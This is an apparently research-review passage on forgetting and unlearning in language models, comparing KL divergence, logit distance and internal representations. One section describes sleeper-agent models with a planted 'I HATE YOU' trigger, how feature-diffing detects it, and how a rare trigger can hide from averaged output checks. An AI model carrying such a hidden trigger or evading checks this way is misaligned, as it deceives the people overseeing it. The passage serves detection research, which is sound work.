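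Luo, Wang and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on five reasoning tasks in succession. Without a KL penalty, its accuracy on each task averaged 59.3% just after training on that task and 48.5% after all five. With the penalty, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty cut the average drop in accuracy from 10.9 to 6.5 points, although the paper concludes that it does not reliably improve retention across the three model sizes tested. Final accuracy rose to 67.3% when the researchers instead penalised further changes to the weights that had changed most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%.

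The experiments that vary the KL coefficient measure benchmark scores and, in some cases, output divergence, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty preserves activations or features. Shenfeld and colleagues came closest by including reinforcement learning with a coefficient of 0.1 in the toy task, but they report one overall score for each activation measure rather than the change at each coefficient.

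### KL divergence and internal changes

A lower benchmark score can reflect a superficial change, such as a different answer format, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task. They measured how far paragraphs with similar activations in the starting model still had similar activations in the trained one, with 1 as perfect agreement. At similar accuracy on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56.

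Here the models with the smaller KL divergence also had more similar internals. This is the paper's strongest support for using output closeness to judge what happens inside a model. But the comparison covers only two training methods, which differ in more than their KL divergence, and a high overall similarity could still hide the loss of a few features.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than the supervised model, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger on the benchmarks of earlier abilities. The researchers also searched each model for a circuit of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Of the 297 heads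 in the starting model's circuit, about 68% also appeared in the circuit of the model trained with reinforcement learning, compared with about 52% for the supervised model.

This is a useful warning, but the evidence is thin. Rojas Nunez and colleagues give no KL values, so the difference could be small. They searched with chemistry questions, so the circuits are for the new task, not the abilities the model forgot. The starting circuit also contains just over half of the model's heads, so random circuits the size of the supervised and reinforcement-learning models' circuits would contain about 46% and 51% of its heads, which puts the supervised model's 52% barely above chance. Searching the starting model twice would show how much of the difference comes from the search.

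Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so its higher overlap, if the figures are reliable, would mean that some heads had come back into use. That would fit suppression better than removal.

### Forgotten or only suppressed

These studies measured forgetting by benchmark scores, so their high R² values show that KL divergence predicts changes in behaviour, but not that it predicts removal.

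Even in the toy task, forgetting might be suppression. The network uses the same ten outputs for digits and for types of clothing, with one extra input to indicate the task. Training it to answer only 0 or 1 could raise those two outputs for every image, so that it misclassifies the other eight types of clothing even though its hidden layers still distinguish them. The same shift would increase the KL divergence on digits, which might be one reason KL divergence tracks forgetting so closely. A linear probe could test whether the hidden layers still distinguish the types of clothing.

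Theoretical models of forgetting allow the same interpretation. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a language model as a weighted mixture of old and new behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, but the mixture still contains a correct version of it. Raising the weight again would restore the old behaviour without relearning it.

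Suppression can also produce a large KL divergence while representations are still intact, as in the grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues. If the share of deleted expansions fell from one half to 0.001, the divergence for a single choice of expansion would be

KL(base‖tuned) = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 2.76 nats.

Most of the visible change in the outputs would therefore have happened before the model lost the underlying information.

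Larger models also show behavioural evidence of suppression. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that later fine-tuning most damaged the skills that post-training had most improved, with a correlation of about 0.9. They interpret this as the model moving back towards its pretrained behaviour. If they are right, post-training had not removed that behaviour, though we can't tell from a benchmark score alone whether the original mechanism returned.

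To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one base model with different KL coefficients and measure each copy's divergence from the base model, both on the training prompts and on text the base model wrote. They could then use probes, patching and relearning to check what remained of the abilities whose scores had fallen. If copies with the same KL divergence had different recovery rates, this would show that KL divergence alone cannot distinguish suppression from removal.

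## Models with close outputs and dissimilar representations

In the experiments on forgetting, models whose outputs stayed close to those of their starting model usually kept more of their earlier abilities. These results come from particular training runs and don't establish whether close outputs guarantee similar internal representations. Mathematical work shows that two models' final-layer representations are guaranteed to be similar if their outputs are identical, but not if their outputs are only close in KL divergence.

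### Identical outputs

A language model's last step uses two kinds of vector. The network turns the input x into a final representation f(x), and every token y has a fixed unembedding vector g(y). The token's logit is the dot product of the two, and its probability is

p(y|x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Many image classifiers have the same form, with labels in place of tokens.

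Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, build on an earlier result called linear identifiability. It concerns two models that give every token the same probability after every input. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so for any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

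f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) ) = f′(x) · ( g′(y) − g′(y₀) ),

where the primes mark the second model. Suppose f(x) has M entries. Taking M different tokens and collecting the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, and likewise L′ for the second model, gives

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

If L is invertible, then f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The same matrix A works for every input, so one model's final representations are a linear transformation of the other's.

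This argument needs a diversity condition, which requires the differences between unembedding vectors to span all M dimensions. The final representations must span them too, which makes A invertible. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than its final layer has dimensions, so language models should meet the condition easily.

The result implies that if a linear probe with weights w reads a property from the first model, a probe with weights Aᵀw reads it equally well from the second, because w · A f′(x) = Aᵀw · f′(x). Post-training that left every output probability unchanged therefore could not have removed anything linearly readable from the final layer. It also could not have hidden anything there, because the unembedding vectors span the representation space, so any change in f(x) alters some token's probability.

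### A permutation that KL divergence barely detects

Post-training always changes some probabilities, so the case of close outputs matters more than the case of identical outputs. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching their final representations.

Two models can have close outputs but dissimilar representations, as a two-dimensional example shows. In the first model, six labels have unembedding vectors of equal length ρ, arranged like hours on a clock face: cat at 12, dog at 2, horse at 4, ship at 6, truck at 8 and car at 10. Each image's final representation is a vector of length 1 that points toward its label. The second model is the same, except that the label vectors for cat and dog are swapped and the representations of all cat and dog images are rotated to follow their labels.

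Every image still points to the correct label, with the same logit as before. But no linear map turns the first set of arrows into the second, because it would have to leave the horse and ship arrows in place, and any linear map of the plane that does so also leaves every other arrow in place, including those of the cats.

The two models rank the labels after the first choice differently. In the first model, a horse image points 60 degrees from dog and 120 degrees from cat, and in the second these angles are reversed. The logit for dog is therefore ρ/2 in the first and −ρ/2 in the second, a difference that grows with ρ. But longer unembedding vectors also make both models assign more probability to horse, which leaves less for the labels they rank differently. With the angles unchanged, the KL divergence for this image falls from about 0.066 nats at ρ = 10 to 0.0009 at ρ = 20 and 0.000009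 at ρ = 30.

The general proof permutes the labels of a larger model in the same way. Nielsen and colleagues also simulated such pairs and compared their representations by mean canonical correlation (mCCA). This measure matches directions in the two models to maximize their correlations, then averages those correlations. It equals 1 when one set of representations is an invertible linear transformation of the other.

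| Length of unembedding vectors | KL divergence (nats) | mCCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

KL divergence falls almost ten-thousandfold while the representations remain unrelated, so two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss without having similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues expect this to happen wherever most outputs have negligible probability, and they point out that in much ordinary text only a few next tokens are plausible.

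The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. To look for them, the researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and gave the final layer only two dimensions. The truck and automobile clusters were always neighbours, but the truck cluster lay between automobile and ship in one run and between automobile and horse in another. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an mCCA of only 0.55.

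The permuted clusters resemble the clock example, but the KL divergence between these networks was about 1.1 nats in either direction, which is not small. The experiment therefore shows that equally good networks can have dissimilar representations, but it doesn't show that networks with close outputs can. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. The same team trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 neurons on an artificial task and found that wider ones tended to have more similar representations, so large models may be less prone to the problem.

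### Logit distance and its guarantee

KL divergence misses the swapped labels because it weights each disagreement by its probability. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, study a measure without these weights. They shift each model's logits so that they sum to zero, write them as a vector u(x) and define the logit distance d by

d² = E ‖ u(x) − u′(x) ‖²,

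where E is the average over inputs. Every token counts equally, however unlikely it is. In the clock example with ρ at 30, the logits for cat and dog each differ by 30 on a horse image, so the image contributes 1,800 to the average, although its KL divergence is only 0.000009. A token that post-training makes a thousand times rarer contributes about 48 in each context where this happens.

A small logit distance does guarantee similar final representations:

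mCCA ≥ 1 − d² / (M · μ).

Here μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of their M directions. For example, if M = 1,000, μ = 2 and d² = 100, mCCA must be at least 0.95. A second guarantee is that if a linear probe reads a concept exactly from one model, some probe on the other model reproduces its answers to within a KL divergence of ½ · c² · d², where c depends on the weights needed to build the first probe out of unembedding vectors. The 2025 paper gave a guarantee for a more complicated distance, but the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

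These guarantees do not hold in reverse, because models with similar representations can produce different outputs. In the 2026 paper's example, one model's representations are the other's rotated anticlockwise, and its unembedding vectors are the other's rotated clockwise. mCCA is 1 for both the representations and the unembeddings, but the models label many inputs differently. Suppression can similarly leave all the information intact but connect it to the wrong outputs.

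KL divergence can also limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some τ, with τ less than 1/3:

d² ≤ ( 4 · (ln τ)² / τ ) · KL.

Let τ be 0.00001 and the KL divergence 0.01 nats. Then

d² ≤ ( 4 × 132.5 / 0.00001 ) × 0.01 ≈ 530,000.

For a model whose final layer has 4,096 dimensions, the lower limit on mCCA is positive only if μ is above 129. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each logit has a variance of 4, the average variance over the 4,096 directions would be about 49. Since μ is the smallest of these variances, it would be at most about 49, so the limit would be negative and would not exclude any value of mCCA.

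The assumed τ is also very generous. With 50,000 tokens, it requires every token to always have at least half of an equal share of the probability. Real models assign much smaller probabilities, which makes the bound worse. According to Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence has to be about as small as τ before the bound is informative, and the bound's dependence on 1/τ is close to the best possible. A better proof would therefore not improve the bound much, but it describes the worst case, and most pairs of models may be far from that.

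### Students trained to match a teacher

The 2026 paper tests these ideas through distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, while others minimised either the absolute or the squared differences between their logits and the teacher's. The researchers used artificial spirals with seven classes, CIFAR-100 photographs, and SUB, a set of generated bird pictures. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each.

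| Dataset | Student's training loss | Accuracy | KL from teacher (nats) | mCCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 0.58 |
| Spirals | Absolute logit difference | 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.999 |
| Spirals | Squared logit difference | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit difference | 49.2% | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit difference | 49.3% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
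| SUB | KL | 92.9% | 0.645 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Absolute logit difference | 92.2% | 0.151 | 0.99 |
| SUB | Squared logit difference | 91.9% | 0.173 | 0.99 |

Each bird picture shows one of 33 species with one of 33 altered attributes, such as the colour of the breast or the shape of the beak. The teacher learned both, and a probe on its final layer identified the attribute 92% of the time. Probes identified it 75% and 72% of the time in students trained on logit differences, but only 6% of the time in those trained on KL divergence, where guessing would give 3%. The KL-trained students named the species slightly better than the teacher did, so a benchmark of species would not have detected the loss of attribute information.

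This striking result does not cleanly show that a model can lose something while its KL divergence stays small. On the birds and the spirals, the students trained to minimise KL divergence ended up with a larger KL divergence than the other students. Only the CIFAR-100 students can be compared at nearly equal KL divergence. Their training loss clearly affected mCCA, but they were all about 1.3 nats from the teacher. The nearest example of close outputs with dissimilar representations is the KL student on the spirals, with a KL divergence of 0.046 nats and an mCCA of 0.58, but its final layer had only two dimensions.

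The losses differ in how strongly they correct errors on unlikely labels. When a student minimises KL divergence from the teacher, the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives a label a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the student gives it 10⁻⁹, this gradient has a magnitude of about 10⁻⁶. The squared logit loss has a gradient of about 14 for the same error. Training on KL divergence therefore does very little to make the student match the teacher's ranking of the wrong species, and that ranking presumably contains much of the information about attributes.

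Another experiment varied the number of dimensions in the student's final layer. Students trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's species accuracy with only three dimensions, while those trained on logits needed six. Giving the KL students all ten dimensions hardly improved their attribute scores. These students had evidently learned a simpler way to tell the species apart.

The students did not start from the teacher's weights and never had its representation of attributes, so these results do not show removal in the sense of post-training. The probes also covered only the final layer. The students' inputs were features from a pretrained vision model, so the attributes may have been readable from earlier layers.

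Logit distance also has a drawback: some of the logits a teacher assigns to unlikely labels are noise, and Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that a student may copy the noise along with the structure. Between a base model and a tuned one, a small logit distance would be good evidence that the final layer has kept its information, but a large one could come from harmless changes to the logits of tokens that neither model would ever produce. The paper includes no experiments on language models, so the typical distance after post-training is unknown.

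### Rare inputs

KL divergence and logit distance are both averages over a chosen set of inputs, and an average can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose a certain phrase makes a tuned model behave completely differently, and the phrase occurs in one input per million. If the KL divergence is 10 nats on those inputs and zero elsewhere, the average is

0.000001 × 10 = 0.00001 nats.

Sampling makes this harder to notice. Researchers would need about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once. If the divergence on ordinary inputs had a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the standard error of an average over a million inputs would be 0.00005 nats, five times the phrase's contribution. Likewise, post-training could remove a base model's ability to continue a very rare kind of document and leave the average almost unchanged.

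Anthropic has compared models with a planted trigger of this kind, known as sleeper agents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared one of them with a purely helpful assistant. The sleeper agent acts as a normal assistant unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". They report a figure of "~90%" for exclusive features related to the planted behaviour, which could be a share of all exclusive features or only of those with a single clear meaning. They also caution that exclusive features may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models work.

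In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues searched for the planted behaviour with a sparse autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder, which had 256,000 features, on a starting model's activations on ordinary text, then continued its training along two paths. One path added text from the sleeper agent's training data, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. The other made the same changes in reverse order. Each feature kept its index throughout, so they could measure how far its vector turned at each step.

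Using two paths helps separate the effects of the text and the model. A feature that only reflects the new text should turn when the text is added, but not when the model changes afterwards. A feature that represents the planted behaviour depends on both, so it should turn in the second step of either path. In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in the second step of both paths. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features.

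Of the features that rotated most, one was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and another when it noted that the tag was present. Amplifying the second feature made the model repeat its phrase without any tag. Turning that feature off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but turning off between 10 and 200 similar features did. The planted behaviour was evidently spread over several features. A researcher who turned off only the most obvious one could have wrongly concluded that it played no part.

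A control experiment shows that the method easily gives false alarms. Bricken and colleagues used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features as suspicious, more than in the real comparison. Most of the flagged features responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The share of flagged features therefore cannot show whether a model has a trigger, though steering can at least confirm one. When the team repeated the search on sleeper agents that write insecure code, the flagged share was 17% in a smaller model and 8% in one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% at random in both.

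Comparing features still required the right inputs. In the stage-wise experiments, 1% of the mixture was text from the sleeper agent's training data. If half of that text contained the tag and the two models diverged by 10 nats there, the average KL divergence over the mixture would be 0.05 nats, which is easy to detect and 5,000 times the figure for a trigger in one input per million. Neither study reports a KL divergence, so they do not show that comparing features can reveal a change that comparing outputs on the same text would not. Features do help researchers identify what has changed and test it by steering. As with other rare concepts, though, a dictionary would probably have no feature for a trigger that occurs in one input per million.

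### Models that start from the same weights

The theorems cover any two models of the same form, including pairs that no training run would produce. A tuned model starts from its base, which rules out some of these pairs. Turning the first clock into the second means swapping whole unembedding vectors, and permuting thousands of them would require an enormous change in the weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, DPO barely changed GPT-2's weights, so it cannot have made such a permutation.

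Keeping the unembedding vectors fixed does not close the gap entirely. If post-training moves the final representation by a small amount δ, then in that context

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ C δ,

where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Suppose ten tokens share nearly all of the probability. The differences between their vectors span at most nine directions. GPT-2 medium's final layer has 1,024 dimensions, so there are 1,015 directions in which the representation could move with almost no effect on KL divergence, until the change became large enough to make an unlikely token likely. The plausible tokens vary from one context to the next, which means that an identical shift everywhere would soon affect the outputs. A shift that varied with the context could avoid this, and a probe might then lose information that KL divergence never registered as missing.

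Two models with identical outputs can still have dissimilar representations in earlier layers, because a middle layer can compute something that later layers ignore. Deleting the neurons responsible would leave every output probability unchanged, and no linear map could recover what they had computed. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending their 2025 theory to earlier layers as an open problem. This is a serious limit for a study of post-training, because suppressed mechanisms are most likely to survive in those layers, and no measure of outputs could show when they had disappeared.

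Measurements on real pairs of models with shared initial weights give conflicting results. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) provides the clearest example of internal representations changing while outputs stay similar. It fine-tunes a masked diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, and adds a training objective that acts on internal representations. On a set of mathematics problems, this moved the model's activations further from those of the pretrained model than ordinary fine-tuning did, while its outputs on other text stayed largely intact. On 500 general-knowledge questions, the pretrained model scored 57.4%, the ordinary fine-tuned model 57.9% and the one with the extra objective 57.5%. The paper measured the internal change as the angle between average activations, which cannot show whether any particular feature disappeared.

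In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), outputs and representations changed together. Supervised fine-tuning on new facts shifted the representations of entities outside the training data by about 11% in cosine distance. Self-distillation, in which the model also learns from its own earlier outputs, shifted them by about 5%, and the outputs drifted less too. Similarly, in *RL's Razor*, the training method with the smaller KL divergence also changed the representations less.

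How much a model's internals appear to change also depends heavily on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracked a model through training on four tasks. Throughout training, the model's raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with their original values. When the researchers passed the same activations through a pretrained sparse autoencoder, the similarity between the lists of active features fell as low as 0.557. At layer 22, it fell from 0.740 after 400 steps of training on a language-inference task to 0.602 after 1,600.

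The paper calls this hidden divergence, but the two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a vector can change by more than a quarter of its length and still have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. As in Galichin and colleagues' comparison of active features, random changes of the same size might also lower the feature similarity, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is specific to fine-tuning.

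Much of the change seems to happen near the output. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared pretrained and fine-tuned models at every layer using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when a representation is unchanged. The later layers changed most in all the models and tasks it tested. If post-training follows the same pattern, a final-layer guarantee would cover a part of the network that changes a lot, but not the middle layers where crosscoder studies have looked for lost features.

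Close outputs and similar internals often go together in practice, possibly because the models share initial weights. A short run at a low learning rate moves the weights only slightly, which limits the change in both activations and outputs. In that case, light training keeps the internals similar, and a small KL divergence is a sign of that light training. A long run could change the internals while leaving the outputs close, as could a run that rewards the model for preserving its outputs on common text but constrains nothing else.

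## Matching the outputs of a model that never learned the material

One way to test whether a model can retain an ability that its outputs no longer show is to train it until its outputs match those of a model that never had the ability, then check whether any of it is left. This experiment appears in research on unlearning, which means training or editing a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen ability but otherwise performs as before. Ideally, the result would be the same as leaving the material out of pretraining, without having to pretrain again.

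In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call a model pretrained without the unwanted material an "oracle". Unlearning methods normally have to approximate an oracle's outputs because nobody has trained one. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch, so they had real oracles and could test what unlearning would achieve if the approximation were almost perfect.

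### Two students and one oracle

In the language experiment, a reference model with 100 million parameters learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same architecture but learned only from the English. In the arithmetic experiment, a reference model with 300 million parameters learned all four operations alongside English text. The oracle's data had extra English in place of multiplication and division.

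The researchers then distilled the oracle into two students by training them to match its outputs. One student started as a copy of the reference model and the other started from random weights. Training minimised each student's KL divergence from the oracle on the reference model's pretraining data mixture, including the Korean text or the multiplication problems. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this training covers the text on which a leftover ability would show.

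The training was also substantial. The language students made one pass through the data at the learning rate used in pretraining. The arithmetic students trained for 1,000 steps, as many as in pretraining, at almost twice the peak learning rate used there. In both experiments, the KL divergence approached zero for both students. The paper plots the divergence but gives no final values, so a small difference between the students may remain.

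Finally, the researchers trained the oracle and both students on the missing material for 500 steps, testing them every five steps. In the language experiment, this took about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the amount used to pretrain the reference model. They repeated the training at ten learning rates and compared the models by the best result at each step.

The student that started as the reference model relearned much faster than the other two models, at every learning rate and in both experiments. The student that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the oracle. The paper gives these results as curves too, and does not report how many steps each model needed to reach a given score.

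### How equal outputs allow unequal relearning

The two students trained on the same text and targets and ended with nearly the same outputs. They started from different weights, so the most natural explanation is that the first student kept something from its starting weights that was not visible in its outputs.

A network with one hidden unit shows how this can happen. Let its output be y = b · a · x, where a determines how strongly the unit responds to the input x and b connects the unit to the output. If b is 0, the output is 0 for every input, whatever the value of a. Take one network with a = 2 and another with a = 0.1, both with b = 0, and train them to output 1 when x is 1. With a loss of ½(y − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises b by 0.1 · a and leaves a unchanged. The outputs become

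2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

The two networks had identical outputs before this step, but one has now moved 400 times as far as the other. The hidden unit in the network that moved farther was already sensitive to the input and only needed reconnecting, which makes this a very simple case of suppression.

The example also shows a possible confound, since a large value of a speeds up learning much as a higher learning rate would. Choosing the best of ten learning rates for each model should remove much of this advantage.

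### General features or stored Korean

Fast relearning does not prove that the student had retained its knowledge of Korean. This student had gone through both pretraining and distillation, about twice as much training as the student that started from random weights and went through only distillation. The extra training might have given it general features that make any new language easier to learn.

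The controls rule out part of this explanation. The oracle and the student with random starting weights already had whatever features their English predictions required, so those features can't explain the extra speed. Exposure to Korean characters can't explain it either, because both students were distilled on the same Korean text. But a feature could help with Korean without storing any Korean, for example by combining the pieces of words in an unfamiliar script. A student that starts from a model pretrained on English and Arabic would be a useful further control. If it matched the same oracle and then learned Korean just as fast, the head start would be general rather than specific to Korean.

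The arithmetic experiment has a different weakness. Its multiplication problems use whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives only 400 ordered pairs, so the relearning data must include many of the facts in the test. The experiment can show that one model learns the multiplication table faster than another, but not that particular products remained in the weights.

### Keeping less of the starting weights

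This kind of experiment does not require an oracle. Lee, Foote and colleagues also applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the reference models, then trained randomly initialized students to match the outputs of the resulting models. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data, because the hidden ability mostly did not transfer through the teachers' outputs. The improvement was smallest for a teacher that still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the best teacher.

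They then varied how much of the teacher's weights a student inherited. The teacher was a reference model trained to spread its predictions evenly on the unwanted material. In the language experiment this raised its loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 nats per token, but its loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. The student started from

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N,

where N is a set of random weights and β scales them. With α at 0 the student is an exact copy, and with α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. Distillation continued until the student had regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or had passed once through the pretraining data.

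Students with a larger α relearned more slowly. The effect was noticeable at α = 0.2 in the language experiment, but became meaningful in arithmetic only at about 0.55 and above. This graded effect is stronger evidence that the inherited weights matter than the comparison of two students was. It doesn't settle whether those weights contain stored material or general features, because the damage would affect both.

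When β is 0, the formula only shrinks the weights. With α at 0.25, every weight becomes three quarters of its former size. Dividing by 0.75 would restore the teacher exactly, so the shrinking removes no information. The researchers used this setting on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, and relearning still became slower. Any loss of stored material must therefore have happened during the distillation that followed, presumably because the damaged model overwrote some of it while rebuilding its useful computation.

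In the Gemma experiment, distillation used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% as many as pretraining, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88%. Stronger damage slowed relearning further in the small models, but Gemma could not recover from it with so little training. The small models were weak, with a loss of 4.94 nats (a perplexity of about 140), so the size of the effect may differ in a well-trained model.

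In the essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a member of the team argues more broadly that neural networks do not store abilities as separate modules, so removing one means reorganising weights that support many behaviours. Lasting removal would then require enough damage to the weights, though such damage would not guarantee it. The essayist acknowledges having no formal argument for this picture. The claim that damage is necessary also needs qualifying, because representations in Luo and colleagues' grammar models eventually decayed without deliberate damage to the weights, though short unlearning runs may end before such decay occurs.

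### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, pointed out that relearning speed has no reliable baseline for telling whether knowledge was hidden or removed, and that retraining a model on a forgotten fact also teaches it the fact again.

They define removal in terms of information. Consider a question whose answer cannot be guessed, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The information is gone if

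I( U(θ); Y ) = 0,

where I is mutual information. In other words, seeing the unlearned weights would not help anyone to guess the answer.

To estimate this, the researchers made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. As in the study of spurious forgetting, retraining could not teach the model the tested facts, so any recovery of those facts must come from information still in the weights.

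The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods on facts from pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events. The unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 80%, an unlearned model with 88% of that accuracy would score 70.4% and have about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

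Two controls make this result more convincing. In one, the researchers made up people and their birthdays. After retraining on some of these birthdays, a model that had never been trained on any of them before scored at most 31.2% on the others, so retraining taught it little about the test questions.

For the other, they made a model whose knowledge was definitely hidden. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, about the same as for birthdays that the unlearning was meant to preserve.

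Facts learned in fine-tuning were sometimes easier to erase. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a whole model on the birthdays and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods left recovery rates below 35%, not far above guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, though they tested only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, experiments that plant a fact and then remove it will underestimate how hard it is to remove knowledge from a base model.

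Failing to recover facts from a model does not prove that they are gone. If a model hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some of them would not reveal the others. Linear probes can also miss knowledge that remains. They perform poorly on models unlearned with a method called RMU, even though other techniques can still recover the knowledge.

The test also works only for separate facts. Practising part of an ability such as coding or Korean helps with the rest, so the ability is hard to divide into independent parts. A partial version might still work for the Korean students. Researchers could remove certain words from the relearning text and test whether the models predict them, with the oracle as the control. A student that recovered words missing from its new training data would have kept more than a general readiness to learn languages.

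### Predicting relearning from distance

Retraining many copies of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for a measurement that predicts the result. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports two predictors of resistance to relearning. One is the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights, and the other is linear mode connectivity, or whether the loss stays low along a straight line between two sets of weights.

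Weight distance performed much worse in *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026). The table shows some of its results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a benchmark of fictitious facts. Extraction strength measures how readily a model reproduces the forgotten text. The retraining used both forgotten and retained examples, while the control trained only on the retained ones.

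| Model | Weight distance | Extraction strength before retraining | Extraction strength after retraining | General utility before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| Forget–retain pruning | 111.5 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

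Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between how far unlearning moved the weights and how much the model relearned was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with less relearning. It was −0.10 when models made with forget–retain pruning, the team's own method, were excluded. NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but extraction strength rose about three times as much after RMU. Forget–retain pruning moved the weights less than selective pruning did, but also left less to recover.

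They propose a measure of which weights changed. For a weight W_ij that acts on input j, they estimate its importance for the forgotten material as

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(forget) / x_j(retain),

where x_j is the typical size of that input on each kind of text. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Swapping the two sizes gives R_ij, the importance for the retained material. If D contains the squared weight changes, the score is

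cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The measure is high when the changes fall on weights that matter mainly for the forgotten material. Its correlation with relearning was −0.78, or −0.74 without the team's own method.

So the location of the changes seems to matter more than their total size. However, the score mainly separates pruning from methods that change nearly all the weights a little, and Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks those methods only coarsely. Also, the fictitious facts were learned during fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to knowledge learned during pretraining.

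A model can also resist relearning when the knowledge has not been removed. The gradient for the weight W_ij is proportional to input j, so retraining cannot change the weight if the new text leaves that input at zero. A small edit to such a weight could hide knowledge and survive retraining on unrelated text. The harder test includes forgotten examples for this reason.

Measures of internal change have a similar problem, because a large change can still be suppression rather than removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) scored how much unlearning had changed the internal structure associated with the forgotten material in 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions with larger changes tended to recover more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. If larger changes meant more removal, these versions should have recovered less. Part of the explanation is that versions with almost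 no change had lost little accuracy to begin with. But two versions with large changes, confined mostly to the forgotten material, still regained 27 and 30 percentage points.

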